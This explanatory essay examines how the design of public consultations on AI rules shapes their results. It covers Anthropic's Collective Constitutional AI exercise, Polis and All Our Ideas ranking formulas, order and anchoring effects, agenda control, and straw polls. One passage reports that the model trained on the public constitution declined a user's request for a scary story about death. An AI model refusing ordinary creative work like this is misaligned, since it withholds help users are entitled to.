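The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. The organisers labelled the ideas in each and found that about half overlapped. The public's text puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage something good, while Anthropic's text focuses more on what to avoid.

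Two of Anthropic's concerns are missing from the public version: being suitable for children, and not appearing to give expert medical advice. One of the seeds was that the AI should not act as if it were giving professional advice, "e.g. medical or legal", so participants could vote on that idea, and it didn't make the list. No seed mentioned children, so the public may have rejected that concern or it may never have come up. An advantage of putting a developer's existing rules on the first ballot is that a missing rule is more likely to be one that people turned down.

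Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they rated the model with Anthropic's constitution as more harmless by a margin that was only just significant. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. It also answered controversial factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows otherwise, while the other model declined to take a view.

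Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls this a success. The comparison shows that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour. It can't show what the order of voting and proposing contributed, because the organisers didn't train a third model on rules that people had written before voting. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which they later thought was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts and so had less chance to affect the model.

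### Whether the seeds made a difference

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have materially affected the outcome. They reason that there were 275 statements after moderation and that only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

The thirty-vote rule weakens this argument. The first participant had to vote on all 21 seeds, the only statements then on the list, before proposing anything. For a rough estimate, suppose the list then grew steadily to 275 statements and Polis picked from it at random, which it doesn't quite do. Someone's first 30 votes would include about 13 seeds when the list had 50 statements, six when it had 100, and two at the end. On average, participants would have read about six seeds before they could propose anything.

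The seeds also show up in the result. A comparison of the published lists reveals nine of the 21 in the public constitution. Five of them are there in merged form, alongside similar statements from participants. The other four, with light rewording, are the sole basis for a principle:

| Seed | Principle in the public constitution |
|---|---|
| "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive." | "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." |
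| "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty." | "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty." |
| Respect for a list of human rights, from "freedom" to "protection against discrimination" | The same rights in the same words, after "Choose the response that most respects" |
| "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." | The response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" that it is valid |

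The first of these is word for word a principle from Anthropic's constitution. The organisers had turned that principle into a seed and, after the vote, back into an instruction. The third appears in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* as an example of how the public's principles resemble the company's, but the organisers had based that seed on the company's principles. Huang and colleagues likewise give two "conflicting public statements" that failed for lack of consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The public did disagree about these statements, but the organisers wrote both, and the public had not raised the subject in those terms.

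Still, the seeds' direct effect was modest. Participants wrote all the material for 66 of the 75 principles. Seeds had no obvious advantage in the vote either, since 43% of them got through, compared with about 41% of participants' statements. If half of the public's principles overlap with Anthropic's, removing all nine that contain a seed would lower the overlap only to about 45%. But the organisers had fixed the list at 95 ideas, so each idea that came only from a seed displaced one from a participant. *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) describes a survey whose organisers avoided this by using seeds to get people started and then excluding the seeds from the later analysis.

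The seeds' indirect influence is harder to judge. One seed was a request for the AI to balance both sides on controversial political issues. It does not appear in the final text, but participants submitted several similar statements, including a request for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". These contributed to the emphasis on objectivity that most distinguishes the public constitution from Anthropic's. Participants may have cared about balance already, or they may have got the idea from the seed. Accessibility for people with disabilities more clearly came from the public, because it was not in any of the seeds.

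The organisers published the anonymised votes and statements, so researchers could investigate whether the seeds influenced later proposals. The number of votes per statement would show how long the seeds stayed in circulation. Statements received at most 139 votes each on average, so if the seeds received several hundred each, far more than a few early voters must have seen them. Similarity between proposals and seeds would not be enough to show influence, because people who have never seen a seed may share its view. But most participants saw some seeds and not others before writing, so researchers could compare them. If those who had voted on the political balance seed proposed balance much more often than those who hadn't seen it, the seed probably had an influence. This comparison would still miss indirect influence, where an early participant paraphrases a seed and later participants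 read only the paraphrase.

### Voting without discussion

Anthropic called the exercise an online deliberation process, although participants never exchanged arguments. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that letting participants deliberate "could also yield a more reflective public voice". They also suggest showing people examples of how a model behaves, since two people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. The organisers did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, and left that to the model.

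One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the organisers asked the two models for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution began a story about a woman alone in a house at night. The public model apologised and declined. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may well have been thinking of a menacing machine. Showing them even one example like this before the vote would have let them say whether they also meant scary stories.

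## The order in which proposals reach voters

When people can propose and vote at the same time, as they could in 2023, a rule's chances depend partly on when it is proposed.

### Early and late proposals

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe their software and acknowledge that timing affects its results. People who come early never see later statements unless they return, and early statements collect more votes. Only 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's data came back for a second session. A list with 10% more statements drew only about 2% more votes per person. The median participant voted on 15% of the available statements where the list kept growing, compared with 93% where organisers kept it short.

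Suppose that 1,000 people arrive one after another and vote on 30 statements each, while the list grows steadily from 30 statements to 230. The software picks statements at random, and the voters form two opinion groups of equal size. Three statements have the same support, 90% in each group, but join the list at different times:

| When the statement joins | Expected votes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
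| At the start | 306 | 0.80 |
| After 500 people | 86 | 0.78 |
| After 900 people | 14 | 0.66 |

The score is group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates. It falls for late statements because of how Polis estimates those rates. According to Small and colleagues, the estimate for each group is:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Each group's estimate for a statement with no votes therefore starts at one half. If three people in each of two groups vote on a late statement and all agree, each estimate is 4/5 and the score is 0.64. With five unanimous votes in each group, the estimates are 6/7 and the score is 0.73. The effective cut-off in 2023 was 0.723, so the statement would have failed with three votes per group and passed with five. A statement with 90% support in each group needs about 15 votes per group before its expected score passes that cut-off.

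The adjustment prevents a statement with a single "Agree" in each group from scoring a perfect 1 and ranking at the top. If Polis had spread the votes in the 2023 exercise evenly, each statement would have received up to 139, enough to make the adjustment unimportant. A platform that ranks proposals by their number of supporters would put late ones at a much greater disadvantage. In the example, the earliest statement would have about 275 supporters and the latest about 12.

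If moderation is slow, a proposal submitted early can reach voters late. In the largest conversation Gelauff studied, held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, 26% of responses came in the first 24 hours. If a moderator had taken that day to approve a statement, it would have missed the chance to reach those voters. Fixing a typo can also delay a proposal, because organisers can't edit statements on Polis. They have to reject the original and submit a corrected version, which starts without the original's votes.

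### How Polis chooses the next statement

Until January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same chance of appearing next. Since then, its designers have intended it to give each statement a weight, and to show statements with higher weights more often:

weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

Here a and p are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, with the same adjustment as above, and N is the number of votes so far. E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map, so statements that separate the groups appear more often. The last factor boosts new statements. It is 9 before any votes, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

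The following weights assume that E is zero and leave out the "Agree" that Polis records automatically for a statement's author:

| Votes so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 5 agree | 13.49 |
| 5 disagree | 0.37 |
| 5 pass | 0.01 |
| 90 agree, 10 disagree | 0.78 |

A new statement is therefore more than six times as likely to appear next as an established, popular one. This helps late proposals substantially, but how often they appear afterwards depends heavily on the first few voters. If five people in a row press "Pass / Unsure", the statement becomes about 75 times less likely to appear than the popular one, and others may not see it for a long time. An unfamiliar rule, such as the one about putting legal counsel ahead of parole officers, could disappear this way before reaching the people who understood it.

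The formula also gives more weight to statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agrees with has 121 times the weight of one everyone disagrees with, if E is the same. Participants therefore see popular statements more often than they would if statements were chosen at random. This might help explain why 84% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70% of the organisers' opening seeds, though participants may also write statements that more people agree with.

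Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis go back to giving all statements roughly equal chances of being shown. Organisers who used the standard software in those months also lost the bonus for new statements. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones to see what difference the change made.

Participants who have already left won't see new statements, whatever weighting the software uses. If 900 of 1,000 participants have finished, a new statement can get at most 100 votes, and those 100 people may differ from the rest. If an organiser recruits programmers in the first week and teachers in the second, only teachers will vote on the last proposals. The organiser could avoid this by recruiting both groups throughout, or by closing submissions and then inviting everyone back to vote on the statements they missed.

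Letting earlier votes influence which statements people see can also help an organiser make a representative selection. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* gives an example in which the organiser selects two of three statements. Half the voters approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve of both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a selection that represents everyone has to include statement 1. The organiser can discover this only if some people vote on at least two of the three. With hundreds of statements, a plan that fixes in advance which ones each voter sees can miss the combinations that matter. In the worst case, the number of voters such a plan needs grows with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements, whereas a method that adapts to earlier votes needs far fewer. The advantage of a fixed plan is that no voter can influence what others see.

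### Choosing between pairs

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes All Our Ideas, a website that shows participants two ideas at a time and asks which is better. Participants can answer as many pairs as they like and add their own ideas. They can't say that they like everything equally, so the votes give a clearer ranking, but an idea can win most of its comparisons even if few people think it is good.

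The website uses a "catch up" algorithm to help newer ideas. The chance that a pair appears next is roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on that pair, with a cap so that no pair appears too often. A pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. Unlike on Polis, an idea that confuses the first few people keeps its chance of reaching others, because only the number of votes matters.

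In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask residents how to make the city greener. It started with 25 seed ideas of its own. Residents submitted 464 more over about four months, and the office approved 244 of them. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents, and in an OECD survey on education, seven of the top ten came from participants. The contributed ideas scored lower than the seeds on average, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so some did very well. Ideas could evidently win despite arriving after the seeds. The comparison doesn't show whether ideas from the last month did as well as ideas from the first.

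Votes were still sparse. New York's 269 ideas form 36,046 possible pairs, and the survey collected 31,893 responses, fewer than one per pair. Each idea appeared in about 237 comparisons on average, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of its overall popularity. The website calculates the score as:

100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

Polis makes the same adjustment, but All Our Ideas gives new proposals a better starting position. A new idea on All Our Ideas starts at 50, the middle of the scale. A new statement on Polis starts at 0.25 if there are two groups, far below the 2023 median of 0.70. If voting ended before anyone voted on them, the idea would rank somewhere in the middle and the statement near the bottom.

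For their own analysis, Salganik and Levy used a more elaborate model that estimates how much each person would value every idea, including ideas that nobody had proposed when that person took part. Its scores closely matched the website's. Polis also fills in missing votes when it draws its opinion map. Grossi objects to this practice because it attributes to people attitudes they never expressed. For AI rules, the objection is strongest when the filled-in votes decide whether a rule passes, since the organiser would be counting support from people who never read the rule.

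### Seeing how others voted

Later voters can often see how earlier people voted. All Our Ideas lets participants look at the results whenever they like, but on a separate screen, so the scores aren't visible while they choose between two ideas. On Polis, the organiser can hide the results, show a short list of consensus and divisive statements, or show the full map of opinion groups. Small and colleagues note that some organisers may prefer to hide the map to avoid influencing people, but in 2021 nobody had yet studied the effect of each setting.

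The best evidence on how seeing earlier results can affect people's choices comes from an online music experiment. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned some visitors to choose without seeing earlier downloads, and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

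The eight worlds' results differed more than those of separate groups who chose independently, and their popular songs were further ahead of the rest. If people had ignored the counts, the rankings should have been similar across worlds. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. An organiser who ran only one world would have seen a clear winner and had no way of knowing that another song could have won.

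The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and inequality and unpredictability increased. The layout also changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a song's position. But a platform that shows everyone the same list of AI rules, with the most popular first, would resemble the second version.

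The effect could be smaller in a vote about AI rules. Visitors to the music site chose which songs to play, so a high count could lead more people to listen to a song as well as make them like it more. Polis and All Our Ideas select which proposals people see, which removes part of this advantage. People may also have firmer views about how an AI should treat them than about an unknown band. But many have never thought about whether an AI should put privacy above honesty, and they could well take a large majority as a hint. Hiding the running totals until voting closes would remove this hint and has few drawbacks.

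Visible votes can also make a majority look better considered than it is. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 written explanations from elections of Wikipedia administrators, in which people vote publicly and in sequence. Later voters more often cast a decisive vote with a thin explanation that deferred to others. The amount of earlier text accounted for this pattern, so it could partly reflect voters reasonably choosing not to repeat a point. Even so, the number of independent judgements may be far smaller than the number of votes.

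*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) points out that when a platform shows arguments alongside proposals, early voters have few arguments to draw on, while later voters have many more. In the paper's standard set-up, how fully voters' selections covered the available arguments varied five times as much within one run as between runs. An organiser could reduce the gap between early and later voters by collecting arguments before the vote opens.

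### Earlier options as anchors

The order of a list can affect how people vote even if everyone sees the same complete list and nobody sees how others vote, because a good option may make the next one look worse. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) present a simple model of this in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*. Each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and considers some of them acceptable. Voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and they rank it above every option they have already seen. They cannot change earlier answers.

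Suppose nine people vote on three wordings of a rule, A, B and C, and all nine find all three acceptable. Four people rank them A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A.

If everyone sees A first, then B, then C, all nine approve A. Only the five people who prefer B to A approve B, and only the two whose favourite is C approve C. If everyone sees C first, then B, then A, all nine approve C, the seven who prefer B to C approve B, and the four whose favourite is A approve A.

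| Order shown | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 5 | 2 | A |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 9 | C |
| Random for each voter (expected) | 5.67 | 6 | 4.83 | B |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row. B is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes. It beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, but loses under both fixed orders.

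Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that no voting rule based on approvals can resist every change of order unless it gives the same result whatever the ballots. But some rules are safe in particular situations. Ordinary approval voting is safe if more people have one option as their favourite than find any other option acceptable. That is not the case here, because four people have A as their favourite and all nine accept B. Another rule, which the paper calls nomination, selects every option that at least one person approves. It is safe when each acceptable option is somebody's favourite, as in this example, but only because it selects all three wordings. An organiser could use it to draw up a long list, but not to choose between the wordings.

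Showing each voter the options in a separate random order stops one option from always coming first. In the model, a voter who accepts everything then always approves their favourite, approves their second choice half the time and approves their third choice a third of the time. B therefore has the highest expected number of approvals. But with only nine voters, A would still get more approvals than B about 30% of the time and tie with it another 23% of the time. With 9,000 voters in the same proportions, B would almost certainly win.

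Random order doesn't remove the anchoring. All nine people accept B, but on average only six approve it. With a 70% approval threshold, each of the three wordings would fall short on average, even though nobody objects to any of them. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou add that giving people different ballots may raise concerns about transparency and equal treatment, and that a procedure may need to be reliable every time, not just on average.

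How much organisers can exploit the order depends on what they know about voters' preferences. If they know nothing, no order is a safe way to get the result they want under approval voting. A safe order can exist if they know how many people consider each option acceptable, or how many rank it top. An organiser who watches the votes come in could learn roughly these numbers, which is a reason to fix the order, or the method of randomising it, before voting starts.

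The model predicts too few approvals when people vote on a long list of principles. Someone who found all 30 statements acceptable and saw them in random order would approve only about four under the model, since 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/30 is about 4. In Gelauff's data, the median participant agreed with 61.5% of statements, or about 18 out of 30. People who have just agreed that an AI should be honest can easily agree that it should also be polite. Anchoring is more plausible when the options compete, as different wordings of one rule do. If there are only a few options, the organiser can show them together and ask for a ranking, as OpenAI did with its four candidate answers.

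### Agendas of successive votes

An assembly that amends a text usually takes a series of majority votes instead of approving each item separately. The order of those votes, called the agenda, can decide the outcome even if nobody is influenced by anchoring. Suppose three people must decide which principle an AI should put first when principles conflict. The first ranks them honesty, privacy, kindness; the second ranks them privacy, kindness, honesty; and the third ranks them kindness, honesty, privacy. Honesty beats privacy by two votes to one, privacy beats kindness by the same margin, and kindness beats honesty by the same margin. This is a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a principle that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

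| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty beats privacy | Kindness beats honesty | Kindness |
| Privacy beats kindness | Honesty beats privacy | Honesty |
| Kindness beats honesty | Privacy beats kindness | Privacy |

Suppose a majority prefers principle A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If voters compare two principles at a time and the winner faces the next one, the principle that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Such cycles can't occur with an odd number of voters if the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter's support falls with distance from their favorite in either direction (single-peakedness), but conflicts between several principles may not fit on one line.

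A Condorcet winner can also lose if the first vote is between groups of options. If the nine people from the previous example each vote for the group containing their favourite, B loses a first vote against "A or C" by 3 to 6. C then beats A by 5 to 4 and becomes the final wording, although seven of the nine people prefer B to C.

Plott and Levine (1978) studied votes of this kind in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They developed a theory of how members would choose between sets of options. After the club voted, they ran experiments, which indicated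 that its decision was not an accident. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision, but they did not know how wide a range of situations this applied to.

Voters who understand the agenda can partly resist it. In the first row of the table, the person who ranks honesty first can see that honesty will lose to kindness. By voting for privacy in the first round, they get their second choice instead of their last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes theories in which such strategic voting greatly reduces the agenda setter's power. It argues that these theories considered too few kinds of agenda, and that the setter has more power once all the kinds common in parliaments are allowed.

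*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which one person makes all the proposals and adapts each to the result of the previous vote. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, that person always gets their favourite outcome, even when voters think ahead. An AI rule can be worded in very many ways, so an assembly in which only the staff can propose amendments may have less control over the text than its majority votes suggest. Letting participants propose amendments too would end the staff's monopoly on proposals, which the result depends on.

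## Asking for positions before or after discussion

By the time an assembly holds its first vote, most members already know how the others will vote from hearing them speak. An organiser can influence when they learn this by having the moderator ask everyone to state a position at the start or to wait until they have talked. The moderator can also take a straw poll, which is a non-binding vote, before or during the discussion. Each of these choices can affect how members listen to one another and how they vote at the end, when the rule is decided.

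### The Geneva experiment

Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested three ways of opening a discussion. On two evenings in March 2012, 122 students in Geneva, 44% of them foreign citizens, discussed whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. An assembly rewriting the canton's constitution was debating the same question at the time.

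The experiment had 12 groups of nine to eleven people, four for each opening, and assigned students to openings at random. Each group talked for about 75 minutes. In the position-first groups, the moderator asked everyone to take a position in their first speech and justify it. In the no-position groups, the moderator asked people only to introduce themselves in their first speech, without taking a stance. The reflection-first groups began with the values, principles and facts that might matter, and after about 40 minutes the moderator asked for positions and reasons. Nobody received briefing material or questioned experts, so the experiment tested discussion alone.

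The students filled in a questionnaire before and after the discussion. The researchers averaged six answers about political rights into a score from 0 to 10, with 10 the most favourable to foreigners. Since every student had already recorded a view privately, the groups differed only in whether and when the moderator asked students to state a view aloud.

| Measure | Position first | No position at the start | Reflection first |
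|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in support | +0.02 | −1.37 | +0.07 |
| Average size of change, in either direction | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Gain in knowledge score | 0.07 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.08 |
| Contributions with a relevant consideration | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Contributions with no real content | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Contributions arguing for more rights | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| Influence of the group's prior opinion | 0.17 (not significant) | 1.14 | 0.49 (not significant) |

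The first two rows differ because opposite changes cancel out in the average. If one student moves up two points and another moves down two, the average shift is zero. Students in the position-first groups changed their views by about a point each, but their group averages hardly moved. In the no-position groups, the changes were larger and mostly in the same direction, against foreigners' rights.

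The last row measures how much a student's change depended on what the rest of the group had thought beforehand. For the no-position groups, the fitted equation is:

predicted change = 1.14 × (median prior score of the other members) − 8.83

The equation predicts that a student's support would fall by about two points if the others' median was 6 and rise by about 0.3 if it was 8. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform played a role, but it can't be the whole explanation. The equation predicts a drop to about 4 even for a student who started at 6 in a group with a median of 6, and so already agreed with the others.

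Arguments don't explain the drop very well either. Explicit arguments against extending rights made up only 1% or 2% of contributions under each opening. If a third of the students' 1,361 contributions came from the no-position groups, those groups made about nine arguments for extending rights and four or five against in five hours of talk. The instruction to hold back applied only to the first speech, but over the whole session only 6% of these groups' contributions took a position, compared with 13% in the position-first groups.

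### Opinion change and the quality of discussion

Organisers often treat opinion change as evidence that a discussion worked. Many people's views on policy rest on little information, so new facts and arguments should change some of them. And if nobody ever changed their mind, it would be hard to justify bringing people together.

But people can change their minds for bad reasons or keep their views for good ones. Baccaro and colleagues cite Philip Converse, a pioneer of opinion research, who saw stable opinions as a sign that people had thought about an issue. Someone who supports the rule "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" may listen carefully to every objection and still support it. In Geneva, the groups with the most opinion change showed no measurable learning and offered fewer relevant considerations than the position-first groups. An organiser who judged the discussions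 only by how far opinions moved would have wrongly rated those groups the most successful.

Baccaro and colleagues also count the direction of the change against the no-position groups, because most political philosophers favour rights for long-term residents. This argument is weaker than the one about learning because it assumes the philosophers are right. It would also be hard to apply to AI rules, where no comparable consensus exists. An organiser can, however, check whether participants learned relevant facts without first deciding which rule should win.

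One reviewer suggested that easily changed opinions might show an openness that leads to better reflection later. Baccaro and colleagues looked for signs of this in the recommendations that students wrote in the last 15 minutes. Students could fill in a form as a whole group, as part of a group or alone, and could add remarks. The reflection-first groups produced 17 forms with 17 remarks, the position-first groups 12 forms with 7 remarks, and the no-position groups 10 forms with 10 remarks. The researchers found no evidence in these results that the no-position groups had reflected more. But counting remarks is a crude measure of reflection, and the position-first groups wrote the fewest even though they had the best discussions.

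The no-position groups also came closest to agreement, splitting into the fewest separate recommendations. An organiser who wants each table to deliver one agreed list of AI rules might therefore prefer their sessions and not notice how little the participants had learned.

The experiment had only four groups per opening, so one unusual group could have had a large effect. If support in one no-position group had fallen by five and a half points while the other three stayed the same, the average change would still have been about −1.37. The participants were all students, who are used to giving reasons for their views, and they discussed one topic for one evening. Many had probably thought about foreigners' voting rights before. People asked for the first time whether an AI should put privacy above honesty may have no settled view to defend, or may make one up on the spot and then feel bound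 to stick to it.

### Learning preferences before sharing information

Psychologists have studied the effect of stating positions early with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member's own information favours the wrong option and only the group's combined information reveals the right one. Suppose three people must decide whether an AI should answer questions about medicine doses or refuse them. All three know the same three reasons to refuse. Each also knows two reasons to answer that the others don't, perhaps from nursing, caring for a relative or living far from a doctor. Each person therefore knows more reasons to refuse than to answer, but together they know six reasons to answer and only three to refuse. If they start by stating their preferences, they will all say the AI should refuse, and may see no need to discuss it further.

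The first three experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) simulated a group discussion on paper. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how participants chose between job candidates. Each participant received some of the information, and later everything the other group members supposedly knew. Before receiving the others' information, some participants were also told which candidates the others preferred, though the researchers had invented these preferences. Participants who weren't told the preferences were more likely to find the best candidate.

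The apparent reason was that participants who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed. The researchers ruled out that participants were reinforcing their own position or had too much to read. Knowing the preferences led to worse decisions even when one of the invented colleagues favoured the right candidate. A fourth experiment, with 180 students in 60 groups of three, found the same effect in real conversations.

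People's own early preferences can also bias them. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues describe how people tend to stick to a poor first choice because they judge new information more favourably when it supports that choice. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the group's discussion, so keeping first preferences private removes only part of the problem.

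Some discussions of AI rules resemble a hidden profile. Participants know different things about how a rule would affect people, and a group that votes too early may never learn what some of its members know. But the experiments make this danger look greater than it is in one respect, because the researchers distributed the information so that first preferences would be wrong. In a consultation on values, first preferences are part of what the organiser wants to find out.

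The lack of a right answer could also make the bias harder to correct. In another hidden-profile experiment, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt varied how clearly participants could show that an answer was correct. When they could show it clearly, they were less biased towards information that fitted their own preferences, but only if they didn't know each other's preferences. Nobody can demonstrate that an AI should put privacy above honesty, so this correction wouldn't be available to people writing AI rules.

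A facilitator might help by drawing out what each person knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three worked on a hiring problem with a hidden profile, meaning that members had to pool what they each knew to find the right answer. Facilitation by a language model raised the share of groups that agreed on that answer from 32.6% to 56.5%. A group writing AI rules would need to consider whether it wanted an AI to guide its discussion.

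### Voting aloud, one after another

A straw poll in which people speak in turn adds another difficulty, because later voters hear the earlier votes. In mock jury studies in 1988 and 1989, James Davis and colleagues varied the timing of straw polls and the order in which jurors voted. They found that the votes a juror had just heard could influence the juror's own. In a jury split three to three, the first three jurors to speak may all vote the same way, and the fourth may take their votes for the general view.

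Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, model how this can distort a result. Each person has a fixed private view between 0 and 1. Option A stands at 0.25 and option B at 0.75, and without any influence people vote for the closer option. With influence, a voter's public position is:

α × (average of the votes so far) + (1 − α) × (private view)

The voter then chooses whichever option is closer to this position. The number α measures how much the voter gives in to the group. Suppose α is one half, A is the rule "The AI should never give opinions" and B is the rule "The AI should give its own opinion when asked". Five people have the private views below, so three of them prefer B.

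| Private view | Vote if people speak from top to bottom | Vote if people speak from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Never give opinions | Never give opinions |
| 0.40 | Never give opinions | Give opinions |
| 0.55 | Never give opinions | Give opinions |
| 0.60 | Never give opinions | Give opinions |
| 0.80 | Give opinions | Give opinions |
| Result | 4 to 1 for the ban | 4 to 1 for the opinion rule |

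The first speaker can decide the result without changing anyone's private view. The tally also doesn't show how close the group is to an even split. A moderator would probably move on to the next rule after a 4 to 1 vote, but after a 3 to 2 vote there would be reason to keep talking.

Boyer-Kassem and Imbert propose that the moderator ask for volunteers for each option alternately, which keeps the count level for as long as possible. In the example, the person at 0.20 might speak first for the ban, then the person at 0.80 for the opinion rule, the person at 0.40 for the ban and the person at 0.60 for the opinion rule. Nobody else would then volunteer for the ban, and the last person would support the opinion rule, which would win by 3 to 2, as it would in a private vote. In their simulations, the procedure removes the effects of conformity in a single round. They have not tried it with real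 groups, and the model covers only choices between two options.

A secret ballot is the obvious alternative. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert object that it is slower and more formal, that it can seem unnecessary when everyone appears to agree, and that secret voters don't have to answer for their votes. The last objection matters for judges and councillors, who should be accountable to others, but much less for members of the public invited to say what they themselves want from an AI.

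*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports that experiments have found groups choose better when members first vote independently and may then revise their votes after seeing the others'. The paper argues that seeing the others' votes before casting an independent one instead harms the group's choices.

### Three kinds of straw poll

Straw polls, or unofficial votes, are common. One study found that two-thirds of juries hold one in the first half hour. Johnson, Awtrey and Ong (2022) tested whether the type of ballot makes a difference. Academy of Management Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* describes how 93 groups of students played counterterrorism teams and decided which of three suspects was the most dangerous. No member had all the information about any suspect. Each group took a straw poll, discussed the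 result and then took a final vote.

The researchers assigned equal numbers of groups to three voting methods. In plurality voting, people chose one suspect. In ranked-choice voting, they put the suspects in order. In multivoting, each person had ten votes to divide between the suspects, for example six for one and four for another.

| Ballot | Right suspect in the straw poll | Right suspect in the final vote |
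|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6% | 31% |
| Ranked choice | 7% | 32% |
| Multivoting | 30% | 45% |

Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so groups using plurality or ranked-choice ballots did no better than chance. Johnson believes that multivoting helped because dividing ten votes made people think harder before the discussion and let them show that they were undecided. The figures fit this explanation, since multivoting's advantage was present before the discussion. Between the two votes, accuracy rose by only 15 points with multivoting, compared with 25 points with the other ballots.

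The advantage in the final vote amounts to about four groups out of 31, which could easily arise by chance. Every group took a straw poll, so the experiment compares ballots with one another and can't show whether a group would do better without a straw poll.

Unlike a group trying to identify a suspect, a group writing AI rules has no correct answer to find, but multivoting could still help it learn more about what people want. In the earlier example of nine people and three wordings of a rule, a show of hands would put A first with four votes, and the discussion would probably start from A. If everyone instead gave five points to their favourite, four to their second choice and one to their last, B would get 39 points, C 26 and A 25. The group would see that B was acceptable to nearly everyone. A ranking would show this too, but not whether people liked their second choice almost as much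 as their first. Johnson warns that dividing points becomes very demanding with as few as ten options, so it suits a shortlist but would not have worked for the 275 statements in the 2023 exercise.

### A private note, a public stance and a published tally

The Geneva experiment seems to support asking for positions early, while the hidden-profile experiments seem to support waiting. Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish between writing a private note, stating a position publicly with reasons, and publishing a tally.

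In Geneva, everyone recorded their views privately in the questionnaire. Members of the position-first groups then also stated a position publicly and gave reasons, so they learned what the others thought and why. Participants in the simulated discussions of Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt learned only which candidates the others preferred, as they would from a published tally. Reasons give listeners something to examine, which might explain why early positions were associated with more learning in Geneva and less attention in the simulated discussions. This is an inference, because no experiment here compared private notes, public positions with reasons, and preferences alone on the same task. The tests also measured different things: the Geneva students answered factual questions about foreigners' rights, while participants in a hidden profile had to find the best candidate.

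A private note is the safest of the three for a group writing AI rules. It can't influence other participants, and it gives the organiser a record of what people thought before they heard the others, as the first survey in a deliberative poll does. Its main risk, which Faulmüller and colleagues describe, is that people who have written down a preference then look for support for it. An organiser could ask for more than a yes or no, such as the best reason on each side, what the participant is unsure about, or how they would divide points between several wordings.

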